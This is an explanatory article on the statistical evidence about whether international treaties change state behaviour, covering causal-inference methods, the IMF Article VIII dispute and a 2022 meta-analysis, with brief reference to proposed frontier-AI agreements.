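# Do international treaties change what states do? The statistical evidence and its bearing on an AI agreement

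## What does it mean for a treaty to change what a state does?

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Governments have used treaties to end wars, draw borders, lower tariffs, ban weapons and promise decent treatment of prisoners. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) reports about 3,000 treaties in effect among groups of states and 27,000 between pairs of states. Lawyers and political scientists have long argued over whether treaties change what governments do or mostly record what they were going to do anyway. They used to argue mainly from examples, but since the late 1990s they have also used statistics to compare many countries over many years.

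The argument matters in practice because governments and international bodies keep proposing new treaties, lately for artificial intelligence. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and for a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Neither call is a treaty, but anyone deciding how hard to push for one would want to know how earlier treaties have done,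 and the record is large enough to measure. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies, pooled the better 82, and concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance.

A verdict like that depends heavily on what counts as an effect.

### From signature to entry into force

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A convention, a protocol or a charter can therefore be a treaty. The test, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, is whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to show that they did not, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain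 and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

A state usually joins a treaty in stages. Negotiators adopt a text, and governments sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state formally accepts the treaty as binding when it ratifies. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Some governments sign but never ratify, as the United States did with the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal force as ratification. A state may also attach a reservation, which excludes or alters a provision for that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would contradict the treaty's purpose.

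Entry into force, the date from which the treaty legally binds the states that have joined, is a separate event. A treaty among many states commonly takes effect once a fixed number of them have consented, and sometimes only if they include a particular category of state. The Vienna Convention of 1969, for example, did not enter into force until January 1980.

These dates matter because statisticians must decide when a treaty could have started to affect what states do. Many treat ratification as the "treatment", in the medical sense, and look for a change after it. Simmons points out that this may understate a treaty's influence, since states that never ratify can still absorb its norms. A government that improves its conduct between signing and ratifying creates a similar problem, because it will seem to have improved before the treaty could have had any influence.

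### Laws, conduct and the problem itself

Suppose a state ratifies a treaty against torture. Its parliament may then make torture a crime, its police may torture fewer people, and people in that country may become safer from violent abuse, whoever commits it. A researcher could measure any of these changes, but none of them guarantees the next. The state may not enforce the new law, or the police may stop torturing people while a militia starts.

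*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) uses "implementation" to mean passing laws, building institutions and enforcing rules, and "effectiveness" to mean observable, desired changes in behavior. This definition of effectiveness deliberately excludes whether the underlying problem got better, though that is what most people would mean by a treaty working. Raustiala excludes it because too many other things affect the problem. An issue serious enough to produce a treaty usually attracts other remedies too, and separating their contributions may be impossible.

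Researchers in different fields measure different outcomes, partly because of what they can count. Studies of trade treaties mostly measure trade, which is the goal of the agreements but does not directly show whether governments keep the rules. Simmons explains that compliance is hard to measure because trade policies cover thousands of products, and without an authoritative ruling it is hard to know which policies break an obligation. Studies of human rights treaties more often score government conduct, such as how much torture takes place. So the common summary that treaties work for trade and not for human rights compares two somewhat different outcomes.

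Mismatches also occur within single studies. Simmons criticizes an influential early test by the legal scholar Oona Hathaway for judging the Convention on the Political Rights of Women partly by the number of women in parliament. A government can fully honor women's right to stand for office even if voters elect very few women.

For frontier AI, the corresponding outcomes might be a statute that requires safety tests, companies that actually run them, and fewer dangerous failures. Evidence on one of these outcomes would be only weak evidence on the others.

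### Compliance is not effect

Compliance means doing what a treaty requires, for whatever reason. The treaty effect is the difference between what a state did and what it would have done without the treaty. People often confuse the two, and a hypothetical example shows how much they can differ.

Suppose a state emits 100 million tons of a pollutant a year and promises in a treaty to cut this by 10 percent, to 90 million. Its oldest power plants are losing money and would close even without the treaty. They close, and emissions fall by 12 percent, to 88 million tons. The state has complied fully, but the treaty effect is zero, because emissions would have fallen to 88 million tons without it.

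Its neighbor starts at the same level and makes the same promise, but the neighbor's economy is booming, and without the treaty its emissions would have risen to 108 million tons. Under the treaty, the government tightens some rules and emissions end at 97 million tons, which is 7 million above the target but 11 million below what they would otherwise have been. Judged on compliance alone, the neighbor would rank below the first state, which met its target without changing anything.

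Raustiala gives real examples of both. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total catch quota at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect and the quotas changed almost nothing. (Some of that compliance was false, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data.) After the Soviet Union collapsed, factories in the successor states shut down and pollution fell, which put those states in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties they had done nothing to carry out.

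His examples of the reverse come from domestic law. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the US Clean Air Act's standards, yet the number of days a year when its ozone exceeded the federal limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to fewer than 60 (an estimate) in 1999. Raustiala grants that other causes may have contributed, but few people would say the Act had no effect.

The whaling pattern may be more common in international law than in domestic law. A legislature can impose a rule on people who voted against it, but states write their own treaties and bind only themselves, so they can choose terms they already know they will meet. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that high compliance may therefore reflect shallow promises. The lawyer Louis Henkin observed that almost all nations keep almost all of their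 obligations almost all of the time, and took this as evidence that international law matters. Raustiala notes that the observation is equally consistent with law that merely describes what states already do.

Some scholars concluded that they should stop studying compliance altogether. Putnam (2019) calls this an over-correction that makes it harder to observe how law affects behavior. That seems right. If governments respond to each other's breaches, for instance, then explaining their behavior requires knowing who broke the rule and when. But a compliance rate alone cannot show that a treaty changed what a state did.

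### What would have happened otherwise

In the example, the second state's emissions would have climbed to 108 million tons without the treaty. That number is the counterfactual, and in real cases nobody observes it. Every figure for a treaty's effect therefore relies on an estimate of the counterfactual, whether or not the estimate is stated.

Occasionally events allow something close to a comparison. Raustiala describes how Montana replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. In the first few months, the share of motorists driving faster than 80 miles an hour rose from 2 percent to 5 percent, so the old limit had probably slowed some drivers even though many ignored it. But most of the very fast drivers came from other states, perhaps attracted by the lack of a limit. To that extent, the change in the law affected who was on the road as well as how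 fast each person drove.

With treaties, that complication is selection, meaning that states tend to join treaties they already meant to obey or that suit them for other reasons. If members behave better than non-members, the treaty may have improved their behavior, or better-behaved states may have been more likely to join. Most of the technical effort in this field goes into telling these two explanations apart, with mixed success.

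Suppose a researcher has a believable comparison and estimates that a treaty cut emissions by 4 percent. The size of that estimated difference is the effect size. The estimate also has a confidence interval, a range around it that reflects the noise in the data. Researchers usually compute the interval so that, if they could repeat the study many times and their assumptions held, 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. If the interval here runs from a 9 percent cut to a 1 percent rise, it includes zero, so this is a null result, an estimate that cannot be statistically distinguished from no effect.

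The data are as compatible with a cut of 8 percent, which would be a major success for many pollutants, as with no effect, so they do not show that the treaty failed. A second study estimates a 0.2 percent cut, with an interval from a 1 percent cut to a 0.6 percent rise. That is also a null result, but it rules out a large effect, and a government would be right to find it discouraging. Most of the information is in the width of the interval, which headlines usually omit. Even a narrow interval can be misleading if the states that joined were different from the start, because more data will narrow the interval without correcting the bad comparison.

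### Reasons to expect an effect, and a reason to expect none

No higher authority makes states keep their promises, so anyone who expects treaties to matter must explain why a government would keep an inconvenient one. Simmons reviews the main explanations.

Reciprocity means keeping an obligation only as long as the other side does, and responding to a breach with a similar breach. It can make an agreement self-enforcing if each party gains more from continuing the agreement than from breaking it, and cares enough about the future for those gains to affect its decision. Reciprocity works well for tariffs but badly for torture, because a government that abuses its own citizens does little harm to other governments, and none of them would retaliate by abusing their own citizens.

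Some treaties include sanctions, or tribunals whose rulings can lead to retaliation, but most have no strong outside enforcement. Punishing a violator is also a burden on the state that does it, so each state hopes another will do it.

Enforcing a treaty through reputation takes less effort. A government that breaks one agreement may find it harder to reach the next, and Simmons cites work by Douglas Gibler showing that governments that abandoned an alliance were much less likely to form new ones for the rest of their time in office. Lawyers often add that breaking a treaty harms a government's reputation more than breaking an informal understanding, because the obligation is more solemn and the wording leaves less room for excuses. Survey experiments by Michael Tomz offer some support for this, as respondents opposed a policy more strongly after learning that it violated international law.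 Simmons warns that such opinions do not translate easily into electoral pressure. Reputation is also a weak restraint where breaches are hard to see.

Other theories explain a treaty's effect through domestic politics. Voters can learn what their government has been doing from the reports of a treaty's monitoring body, and Xinyuan Dai argues that this lets them punish it. In Simmons's own theory, ratification puts an issue on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court and gives campaigners a claim to organize around. These mechanisms require courts with some independence and people who can organize without being repressed, so a treaty could change what some countries do but not others.

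A treaty can also influence states through shared norms. Officials may copy what respectable states do, or someone may persuade them that a norm is right. If these norms spread to states outside the treaty, as they can, comparing members with non-members would miss part of the treaty's effect.

To reduce pollution, states mostly have to change what companies do. Companies have competitive reasons to cut corners, and they press their governments to let them. An agreement on frontier AI would face the same difficulty. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that accountability must reach the companies that build these systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

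Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, expect treaties to have little effect. Simmons quotes Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who attribute most human rights practices to "coercion or coincidence of interest". Realists today seldom call treaties irrelevant, but they usually claim that the same underlying interests produce both the treaty and the behavior, so states would behave the same way without the treaty. On this view, compliance is high but treaties have no effect, so even perfect compliance would not refute it.

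Selection, however, does not prove the realists right. In an exchange over one such case, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) argued in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. It can attract the states most inclined to obey and still hold them to their promise when obeying becomes inconvenient.

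## Why is the effect of a treaty hard to measure?

A treaty can appear to work when it has no effect, because the states that join may be those that would have changed anyway. Suppose forty states negotiate a treaty that obliges each member to cut its emissions of some pollutant by 15 percent in ten years, and twenty of them join. Most members have old power plants that were already going to close, and over the ten years their emissions fall by 20 percent on average. Most non-members have newer plants, and their emissions fall by 5 percent. Both groups' emissions would have fallen by the same amounts without the treaty. A researcher who attributes the difference between the groups to the treaty would wrongly conclude that it cut members' emissions by 15 percentage points.

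Selection can also hide an effect. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) describes an imaginary drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. Only the sick take it, so even a good drug may seem to make people ill. Similarly, if the states with the fastest-growing pollution had joined the treaty to get help, it could have looked useless even if it worked. Medical researchers avoid this problem by assigning the drug at random. Nobody can assign treaties to states that way, so researchers try to find or construct a comparison that shows what the members would have done without the treaty.

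### Four ways to build a comparison

With difference-in-differences, a researcher subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members. This removes any permanent gap between the groups, such as one that exists because members have less coal. It does not rescue the example, however. If both groups start at 100, the calculation is

(80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15,

which is the same wrong answer. The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the treaty, and here they would not have. Researchers usually check this by looking at earlier years. If the members' emissions were already falling faster before the treaty, the problem is visible, and the researcher can allow for each country's own trend. But if the old plants all happened to close in the decade of the treaty, the earlier records will look fine.

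Countries usually join a treaty in different years, so researchers often run a regression with "fixed effects". Country fixed effects account for permanent differences between countries, and year fixed effects account for anything that affected all countries alike in a given year. But this regression also uses early members as a comparison for late ones. If the treaty's effect builds up slowly, early members are still changing because of the treaty when late ones join, and the regression subtracts that change from its estimate of the effect.

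Matching means pairing each member with a non-member that resembles it in characteristics such as income and past emissions. Researchers often match on a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a country with those characteristics would join. Matching assumes that researchers have measured everything important that affects both joining and the outcome. A researcher with data on the age of power plants could pair members with the few non-members whose plants were equally old, find that those had also cut emissions by 20 percent, and correctly report no effect. But if the real cause was a determined environment minister, the data probably would not record that, and the researcher would still report a false effect.

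Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, consider this very unlikely for treaties and retell a case from American elections. Gerber and Green concluded from an experiment in New Haven that telephone calls did not raise turnout. Imai noticed departures from the experimental plan, corrected for them by matching, and concluded that calls raised turnout by five points. Gerber and Green then used the same matching technique to compare two groups of people whom nobody had called. The true effect had to be zero, but they found a statistically significant difference of 5.6 percent.

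An instrumental variable is something that makes states more likely to join but has no other connection to the outcome. Suppose the treaty's organizers chose at random which states their diplomats would visit, and 60 percent of the visited states joined, against 40 percent of the rest. The visits raised membership by 20 percentage points. If emissions fell by 2 points more in the visited states, the estimated effect of joining is 2 divided by 0.2, or 10 points. If the treaty had no effect, emissions would fall equally in both groups and the estimate would be zero. The result applies only to states whose decision the visit changed, and it is wrong if the diplomats also gave advice on filters, because that advice could reduce emissions whether or not a state joined.

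Suitable instruments are rare, and Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, think they are highly unlikely to exist for treaties, because largely the same people decide whether to join a treaty and whether to comply with it. Researchers have often used weather as an instrument because no government controls it, but Braumoeller and colleagues point out that human activity now affects it.

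Synthetic control is most useful when only a few states have joined. The researcher looks for a weighted mix of non-members that followed the same path as the member before the treaty, and then sees where that mix goes afterwards. In this invented case, the mix is half of country A and half of country B:

| | Three periods before | Two before | One before | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
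| Member | 100 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| Country A | 110 | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Country B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 88 |
| Mix of A and B | 100 | 95 | 90 | 84 |

The estimated effect is a cut of 4. To judge whether a gap of that size could be chance, the researcher can repeat the calculation for each non-member as if it had joined, and see how often an equally large gap appears. The method assumes that a mix of non-members that tracked the member before the treaty would have kept tracking it without the treaty. It needs a long record from before the treaty and many non-members, so it is of little use for a treaty that nearly every state has joined.

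### Early changes and effects on outsiders

All of these designs can give wrong estimates when states act before they ratify. Suppose a state that emits 100 starts cutting two years before ratification to prepare for it, and reaches 90 by ratification and 85 afterwards, while comparable non-members stay at 100. The treaty's effect is 15, but a difference-in-differences study that starts at ratification will find only 5. Matching on emissions in the year before ratification also misses the early cut, because it pairs the state with a non-member that emits 90. With synthetic control, the researcher fits the mix of non-members to a decline that the treaty caused, and may find no effect at all. An instrument does not help if the researcher counts only the changes after ratification.

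Researchers can address this problem by moving the start date back, but they then risk crediting the treaty with the changes that led states to join. Choosing the date is difficult in studies of air-pollution protocols.

A treaty can also affect states outside it. Suppose it cuts members' emissions by 10 points, and their demand for filters lowers the price enough that non-members cut their own emissions by 4. A comparison of the two groups will show an effect of 6. If instead some dirty factories move abroad and raise non-members' emissions by 4, the same comparison will show 14, so the treaty will look more effective because it pushed pollution elsewhere.

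The outcome data can mislead as well, for example when human rights monitors apply stricter standards over time.

### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Political scientists argued over many of these problems in the case of Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict current-account payments. Roughly, when a bill comes due for imports or for interest owed abroad, the authorities must make foreign currency available to pay it. A government short of foreign currency has a reason to break this promise. Accepting Article VIII is voluntary, because new IMF members can keep their existing restrictions indefinitely under a transitional arrangement. But a state that accepts it cannot withdraw. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting and has seldom punished violations.

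Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Controlling for economic conditions such as growth, reserves and the balance of payments, she estimated that a typical country had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments if it had not accepted Article VIII and a 69 percent chance if it had, a difference of 18 points. The difference was largest, at about 27 points, two years after a country had last imposed restrictions. After five years, both kinds of country were unlikely to restrict payments (3.5 percent against 5.8 percent), so accepting Article VIII could make little difference. Simmons argued that governments kept their promise not to restrict payments to protect their reputation with investors, especially when they had recently lifted restrictions and had credibility to rebuild.

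She did not correct for unmeasured traits that might have made states both accept Article VIII and comply with it, partly because she saw no obvious way to create an instrumental variable. This was a serious gap, since the IMF generally urged states to accept Article VIII only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions.

von Stein reanalyzed the same data. Among states that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. In those years, after controls, their behavior was statistically indistinguishable from that of states that had already signed. She then estimated three equations together, one for whether a state signs, one for whether signatories restrict payments and one for whether non-signatories do. Each equation has an error term, which collects the influences missing from the data. If the errors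 for signing and for restricting move together, some unmeasured trait, such as a government's belief in open markets, is probably affecting both, and the model can separate it from the effect of the promise.

For signatories, the correlation was −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, so whatever led states to sign also made them less likely to restrict. Once this is taken into account, signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had liberalized, and had almost no effect later. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mostly screened states, because qualifying for it took enough effort to keep out governments that did not intend to comply.

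Simmons and Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen and constrain. They also criticized von Stein's model. It depends on strong assumptions about how the error terms are distributed. It also includes a variable marking every year after signing, which perfectly identifies states that have signed and leaves a model of this type with no valid solution. They added that most of the gap between the two sets of results came from other choices, such as how to control for time. When they reran von Stein's model assuming no selection on unmeasured traits, the estimate one year after the last restriction was 16 points, compared with 13 when they allowed for such selection.

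For their own estimate, they followed 66 states from four years before signing to one year after, and matched them with cases drawn from 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not sign. They matched on past restrictions and on three proxies meant to capture political will: openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and democracy. Between 42 and 47 of the 66 states had a usable match. Signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 17.7 percentage points in the year of signing (95 percent confidence interval −0.7 to 35.6) and by 24.2 points in the year after (3.9 to 43.1).

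These intervals are very wide, and the second contains both von Stein's 13 points and Simmons's 27. The matched states also seem unrepresentative. In one of the matched samples, 66 percent of states still had restrictions the year before signing, far more than in von Stein's full data. So matching appears to have dropped many of the states that liberalized before signing, which her screening argument is mostly about.

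The two sides also disagreed about the fall in restrictions before signing. Simmons and Hopkins argued that if governments lifted restrictions early because they planned to sign, that was an effect of the treaty, so the original estimate may even have been too low. Von Stein thought this less likely because restrictions became somewhat more common again about two years after signing, which is odd for governments building a reputation. Future signatories had also behaved differently from other states long before they signed. The data cannot fully settle this because they do not record why governments lifted restrictions.

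A change of government offers another kind of test, because the new leaders may not share the signers' preferences. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren (2009), in *When Preferences and Commitments Collide*, found that Article VIII still constrained governments after power moved from right to left, but less than before. Braumoeller and colleagues later reanalyzed the case with a model that allows for unmeasured traits and makes weaker assumptions about the error terms. They found both screening and constraint, though the constraint was smaller and longer-lasting than Simmons had estimated. That seems the most reasonable reading of the dispute so far. Even von Stein's first-year estimate was not zero, and the later work makes it hard to argue that the promise had no effect.

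### What happens when the treaty is a placebo

The Article VIII dispute concerns one clause, but Chaudoin and colleagues tested more generally how often the standard methods find an effect where there should be none. They collected 16 published studies of subjects such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature, and reran 94 statistical models from them. They changed each model only by adding a variable for membership in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) or its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). They had left out outcomes that probably had a strong link to the WTO, so membership served as a placebo.

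A result counted as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10 percent of the time. By chance, about nine of the 94 models should have shown an effect. In fact, 32 of them (34 percent) showed one, and 25 of the results passed a stricter 1 percent test. Taken at face value, the results mean that joining the GATT or WTO reduced torture by 4.3 percent and lengthened lives by about 2 percent.

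The trade system may really have such wide effects, so Chaudoin and colleagues repeated the exercise with CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, which covers a tiny share of world trade. The estimated effect of CITES was statistically significant in 27 percent of the models, and the convention appeared to reduce infant mortality by 8.1 percent.

The usual remedies did not help much:

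| Method | GATT/WTO | CITES |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 34% | 27% |
| Country fixed effects | 29% | 36% |
| Country and year fixed effects | 20% | 25% |
| A separate time trend for each country | 17% | 26% |
| Matching | 31% | 22% |

Some remedies also created new errors. In the GATT/WTO models, adding country fixed effects removed 14 false positives but produced eight new ones.

The appendix to *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* describes simulations of 100 countries over 30 years, in which a treaty has an effect of exactly zero but unmeasured influences affect both ratification and compliance. When those influences came only from events common to all countries in a given year, ordinary regression found a false effect in 76 percent of trials, and regression with country fixed effects did so in 84 percent. Fixed effects did worse because they removed harmless differences between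 countries, so the variation over time that caused the bias made up more of what remained. When half of the shared influence came from permanent traits of countries, fixed effects did better than ordinary regression (84 percent against almost 100). A researcher who doesn't know which kind of influence is present therefore can't know whether fixed effects will help. The false-effect rates are so high because the simulated data were built around this one problem, so they are not estimates of how often real studies go wrong.

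The 34 percent figure also needs some caution, because models taken from the same study are not independent and nine of the 16 studies produced no false positives. The rate was highest for economic outcomes, which the WTO might really influence. But it was still 21 percent for political outcomes and violence, about twice what chance would produce, and the CITES results are hard to dismiss. A significant coefficient on treaty membership is therefore fairly weak evidence of an effect unless other evidence supports it.

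Chaudoin and colleagues recommend adding a sensitivity test that calculates how strong unmeasured selection would have to be, relative to measured selection, to account for the whole estimate. A ratio below 1 is a warning, because unmeasured selection could then explain the estimate even if it were weaker than measured selection. In one of their placebo results, WTO membership appeared to raise government revenue by 3.7 percent of GDP. The ratio was 0.72 when they used only the measured traits that theory links to joining, which suggests a false positive. For a more plausible finding, that countries with a demanding entry process traded more after joining, the ratio was 1.89.

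The test depends heavily on judgment. With all the control variables included, the ratio for government revenue was 1.41, and the spurious result looked robust. A rival test in the appendix reversed the ranking of the two examples, making the revenue result look much more robust than the trade result. The researchers preferred their own test because its results fit what theory suggested. That is a reasonable basis for the choice, but it makes the test less informative for someone who doubts the theory.

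### What experiments can add

Experiments solve the selection problem by randomly assigning something other than the treaty itself, usually information. The political scientist Geoffrey Wallace asked American adults about using torture to interrogate captured combatants, and told a random half that this would violate treaties the United States had joined. Support was about 6 percent lower in that half. Because the information was assigned at random, differences between the groups in politics or education are very unlikely to explain the gap.

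A well-designed experiment can also separate the effect of a treaty from that of the moral idea behind it. The legal scholar Adam Chilton asked Americans about solitary confinement in US prisons. He told one group that critics say it violates prisoners' human rights, told another that critics say it violates human rights treaties the country has signed, and gave a third group neither message. Only the treaty message changed support for reform, raising it by roughly 4 percent. Studies of countries over time can rarely separate the two effects, because norms and treaties tend to spread together. Researchers can also run surveys where no data on conduct exist, and even before a treaty does, so they could use them to study attitudes to an agreement on frontier AI.

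Survey experiments on international law measure opinion, which does not easily turn into pressure on a government, so they don't show that a government would change what it does. In a survey by Tonya Putnam and Jacob Shapiro about forced labor in Myanmar, information on international law made Americans more willing to support government sanctions but no more willing to boycott goods themselves. Most of these experiments also used American respondents, though one surveyed about 600 people in Pakistan, who were more supportive of women's rights reforms after learning that a UN body had proposed them.

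Field experiments can measure behavior rather than opinion, and in a country where the problem occurs. For example, a government could send a random half of its police stations a reminder of what the torture convention requires, then compare complaints of abuse between the two halves. But this would measure only the effect of the reminder. Both halves would already be under the convention, so the comparison could not show how the police would have behaved if the country had never joined.

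## What do reviews of the whole body of studies find?

A single study of a treaty can be wrong by chance or because it makes a bad comparison. A meta-analysis, which pools the estimates from many studies, reduces chance error because the errors in different studies partly cancel out. It does little to correct for bad comparisons, because a bias shared by most of the studies remains in the pooled estimate.

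The largest review of treaties grew out of a smaller one. In *Assessing the expected impact of global health treaties*, Hoffman and Røttingen (2015) summarized 90 statistical evaluations of treaties on trade, finance, human rights, conflict and the environment. They concluded that treaties consistently succeed in economic matters and consistently fail to achieve social progress, and suggested that one difference was whether powerful people had an incentive to act on the treaty. They described the studies in words, without pooling the numbers or following a systematic search protocol. Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues (2016) published the plan for the larger review in *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*. They described the same 90 evaluations more cautiously, as showing mixed effects that depended on the type of treaty and its intended outcome.

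### How the 2022 review worked

The fuller review took ten years. Steven Hoffman, who led it, wrote in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* (Democracy Without Borders) that the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 statistical evaluations of treaties. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues pooled 82 of those evaluations, which contained 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties. They considered only treaties among more than two countries, which excluded, for example, the thousands of investment treaties between pairs of states.

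The team described the 82 as the higher-quality studies, but Mathieu Poirier, who led the work with Hoffman, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 had reported their results in enough detail to pool. A study that meets that standard can still be flawed, for example because it compares the wrong countries.

The protocol by Hoffman and colleagues called for assessing the risk of bias with ROBINS-I, a tool that medical reviewers use for studies without random assignment. As *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* explains, raters answer questions about seven possible sources of bias, then grade the overall risk as low, moderate, serious or critical. The grade warns readers about possible bias but does not correct the study's estimate. Several of the seven sources are familiar problems in research on treaties. One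 is confounding, as when a determined minister both joins a treaty and cuts pollution. Another is missing data, which could arise if the most abusive governments publish no figures. A third is selective reporting, where researchers run many models and publish the most striking results.

In the protocol, the team also planned to use random-effects pooling, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study and estimates the average. To look for reasons the results differ, the team then ran a meta-regression. This resembles an ordinary regression, except that each observation is a study's estimate rather than a country, and more precise estimates count for more. The explanatory variables are features such as a treaty's subject or the body that negotiated it. A meta-regression can show that treaties with some feature tend to have better results, but it cannot easily show that the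 feature is the cause, because nobody assigned features to treaties at random and many features occur together.

The researchers wrote down several predictions before they saw the pooled results, which makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. They expected treaties on the economy or national security to have larger benefits than treaties on social welfare or the environment, and they were right about the economy but wrong about security. However, they had based these predictions on the 90 evaluations in the earlier review, which they sent straight to the second stage of screening for the new one. The new review therefore tested the pattern partly on the studies that had suggested it.

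### Standardized scores and sample size

The pooled studies measure outcomes as different as trade, emissions and torture, so the team needed a common scale. The protocol planned to use the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome (roughly, how much it varies). But Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team converted the results to Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample.

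A made-up example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a treaty raises countries' scores on some measure by 4 points, and the standard deviation is 20 points. The standardized mean difference is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2, which is small by the protocol's rule of thumb. Apart from chance, it stays the same whatever the size of the study, while the Z-statistic grows with the sample because the standard error shrinks. With 100 observations of members and 100 of non-members, the standard error is about 2.8 points and Z is 1.4. That is a null result, since Z usually has to exceed 1.96 to be statistically significant. With 1,000 observations in each group, the standard error is about 0.9 points and Z is 4.5. The treaty has the same effect in both studies, but measured by Z it looks about three times as large in the second.

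Comparing Z-statistics probably favors trade treaties. A study of torture in 150 countries has 150 observations a year, while a trade study usually has one for each pair of countries, and 150 countries form 11,175 pairs. Pairs that share a country are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller than these numbers suggest, but trade studies will still tend to produce higher Z-statistics. A large sample cannot by itself make a useless treaty look useful, but it can turn a small benefit, or a small bias in the study, into a high Z-statistic.

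A pooled Z-statistic also can't show how much a treaty achieved. A government that wants to know whether joining would raise its trade by 2 percent or 50 percent has to look at the individual studies.

### One positive result and five null results

Hoffman and colleagues sorted the 53 treaties into six policy areas. The table shows the direction of the results and how many treaties had an enforcement mechanism, a provision that punishes violation. The enforcement counts come from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

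| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement mechanism | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Positive; the 95 percent interval excludes zero |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | Null result |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 in all | 0 | Null result in each of the four areas |

The paper's title describes the five null results as failures to produce the intended effects. But many treaty studies have small samples, and small studies often miss real effects. In the made-up case above, a study with 100 observations in each group would have only about a 30 percent chance of detecting the 4-point improvement. Statisticians call this chance the study's power.

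If half of 200 treaties work and each treaty has one such study, the studies would detect an effect for 30 of the 100 treaties that work. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they would also report an effect for five of the 100 that do nothing. So 35 of the 200 studies, or 17.5 percent, would find an effect. The other 165 would find none, although 70 of those treaties work. A reader who took every null result to mean that the treaty failed would conclude that more than four-fifths of treaties don't work, when the true share is half.

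Pooling reduces this problem. If four independent studies of this size all measured the same true effect, combining them would raise the chance of detecting it from about 30 percent to about 80 percent. The five pooled null results are therefore better evidence than five null results from single studies. But the studies within each area cover different treaties and outcomes. If half the treaties in an area work and half do nothing, the average effect is half that of the treaties that work, and reviewers need at least 16 such studies for the same 80 percent chance of detecting it. A null result for the environment is not very informative when it comes from only five treaties.

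An average can also hide opposite effects. According to Down To Earth, one study in the review found that countries were less likely to practice torture a year after signing the Convention against Torture, while another found that signing made torture more likely. Both studies may be wrong, or the convention may reduce torture in some countries and increase it in others, but averaging the two results would suggest that the convention has no effect anywhere.

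Poirier and Hoffman partly concede the point, writing that many treaties outside trade and finance "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied with rigorous methods". This claim is much weaker than the title of their brief and fits the evidence better.

The review may also have overstated the benefits of treaties. Journals tend to prefer significant results, so studies that find no effect may stay unpublished and be missing from a meta-analysis. The protocol included dissertations and other unpublished work to limit this bias. But if some bias remains, the lack of a clear average benefit in five areas is more discouraging than it would otherwise be.

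### Child labor and the trade treaty

Some of the review's results for individual treaties are surprising. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was associated with less child labor and easier migration to new member countries, and Poirier and Hoffman list these among the largest beneficial effects on social outcomes and civil liberties. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labor, worse human rights practices and no improvement in health.

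Placebo tests cast doubt on this kind of result. In the tests by Chaudoin and colleagues, membership of the GATT or its successor seemed to affect many outcomes that it probably had little to do with. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, describe one way this can happen. Membership hardly ever changes from one year to the next, and neither do many social conditions. A country with a low rate of child labor this year will probably have a low rate next year too. Thirty years of data on one country therefore contain much less information than 30 separate observations would. A test that ignores this may find an effect when there is none.

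The GATT result could still be real, because trade can change household incomes and the demand for children's work. *Child Labor Standards in Regional Trade Agreements* used surveys from 101 developing countries and found that regional trade agreements without a ban on child labor reduced the number of working children and raised school enrollment. This makes the GATT result more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the study covered different agreements.

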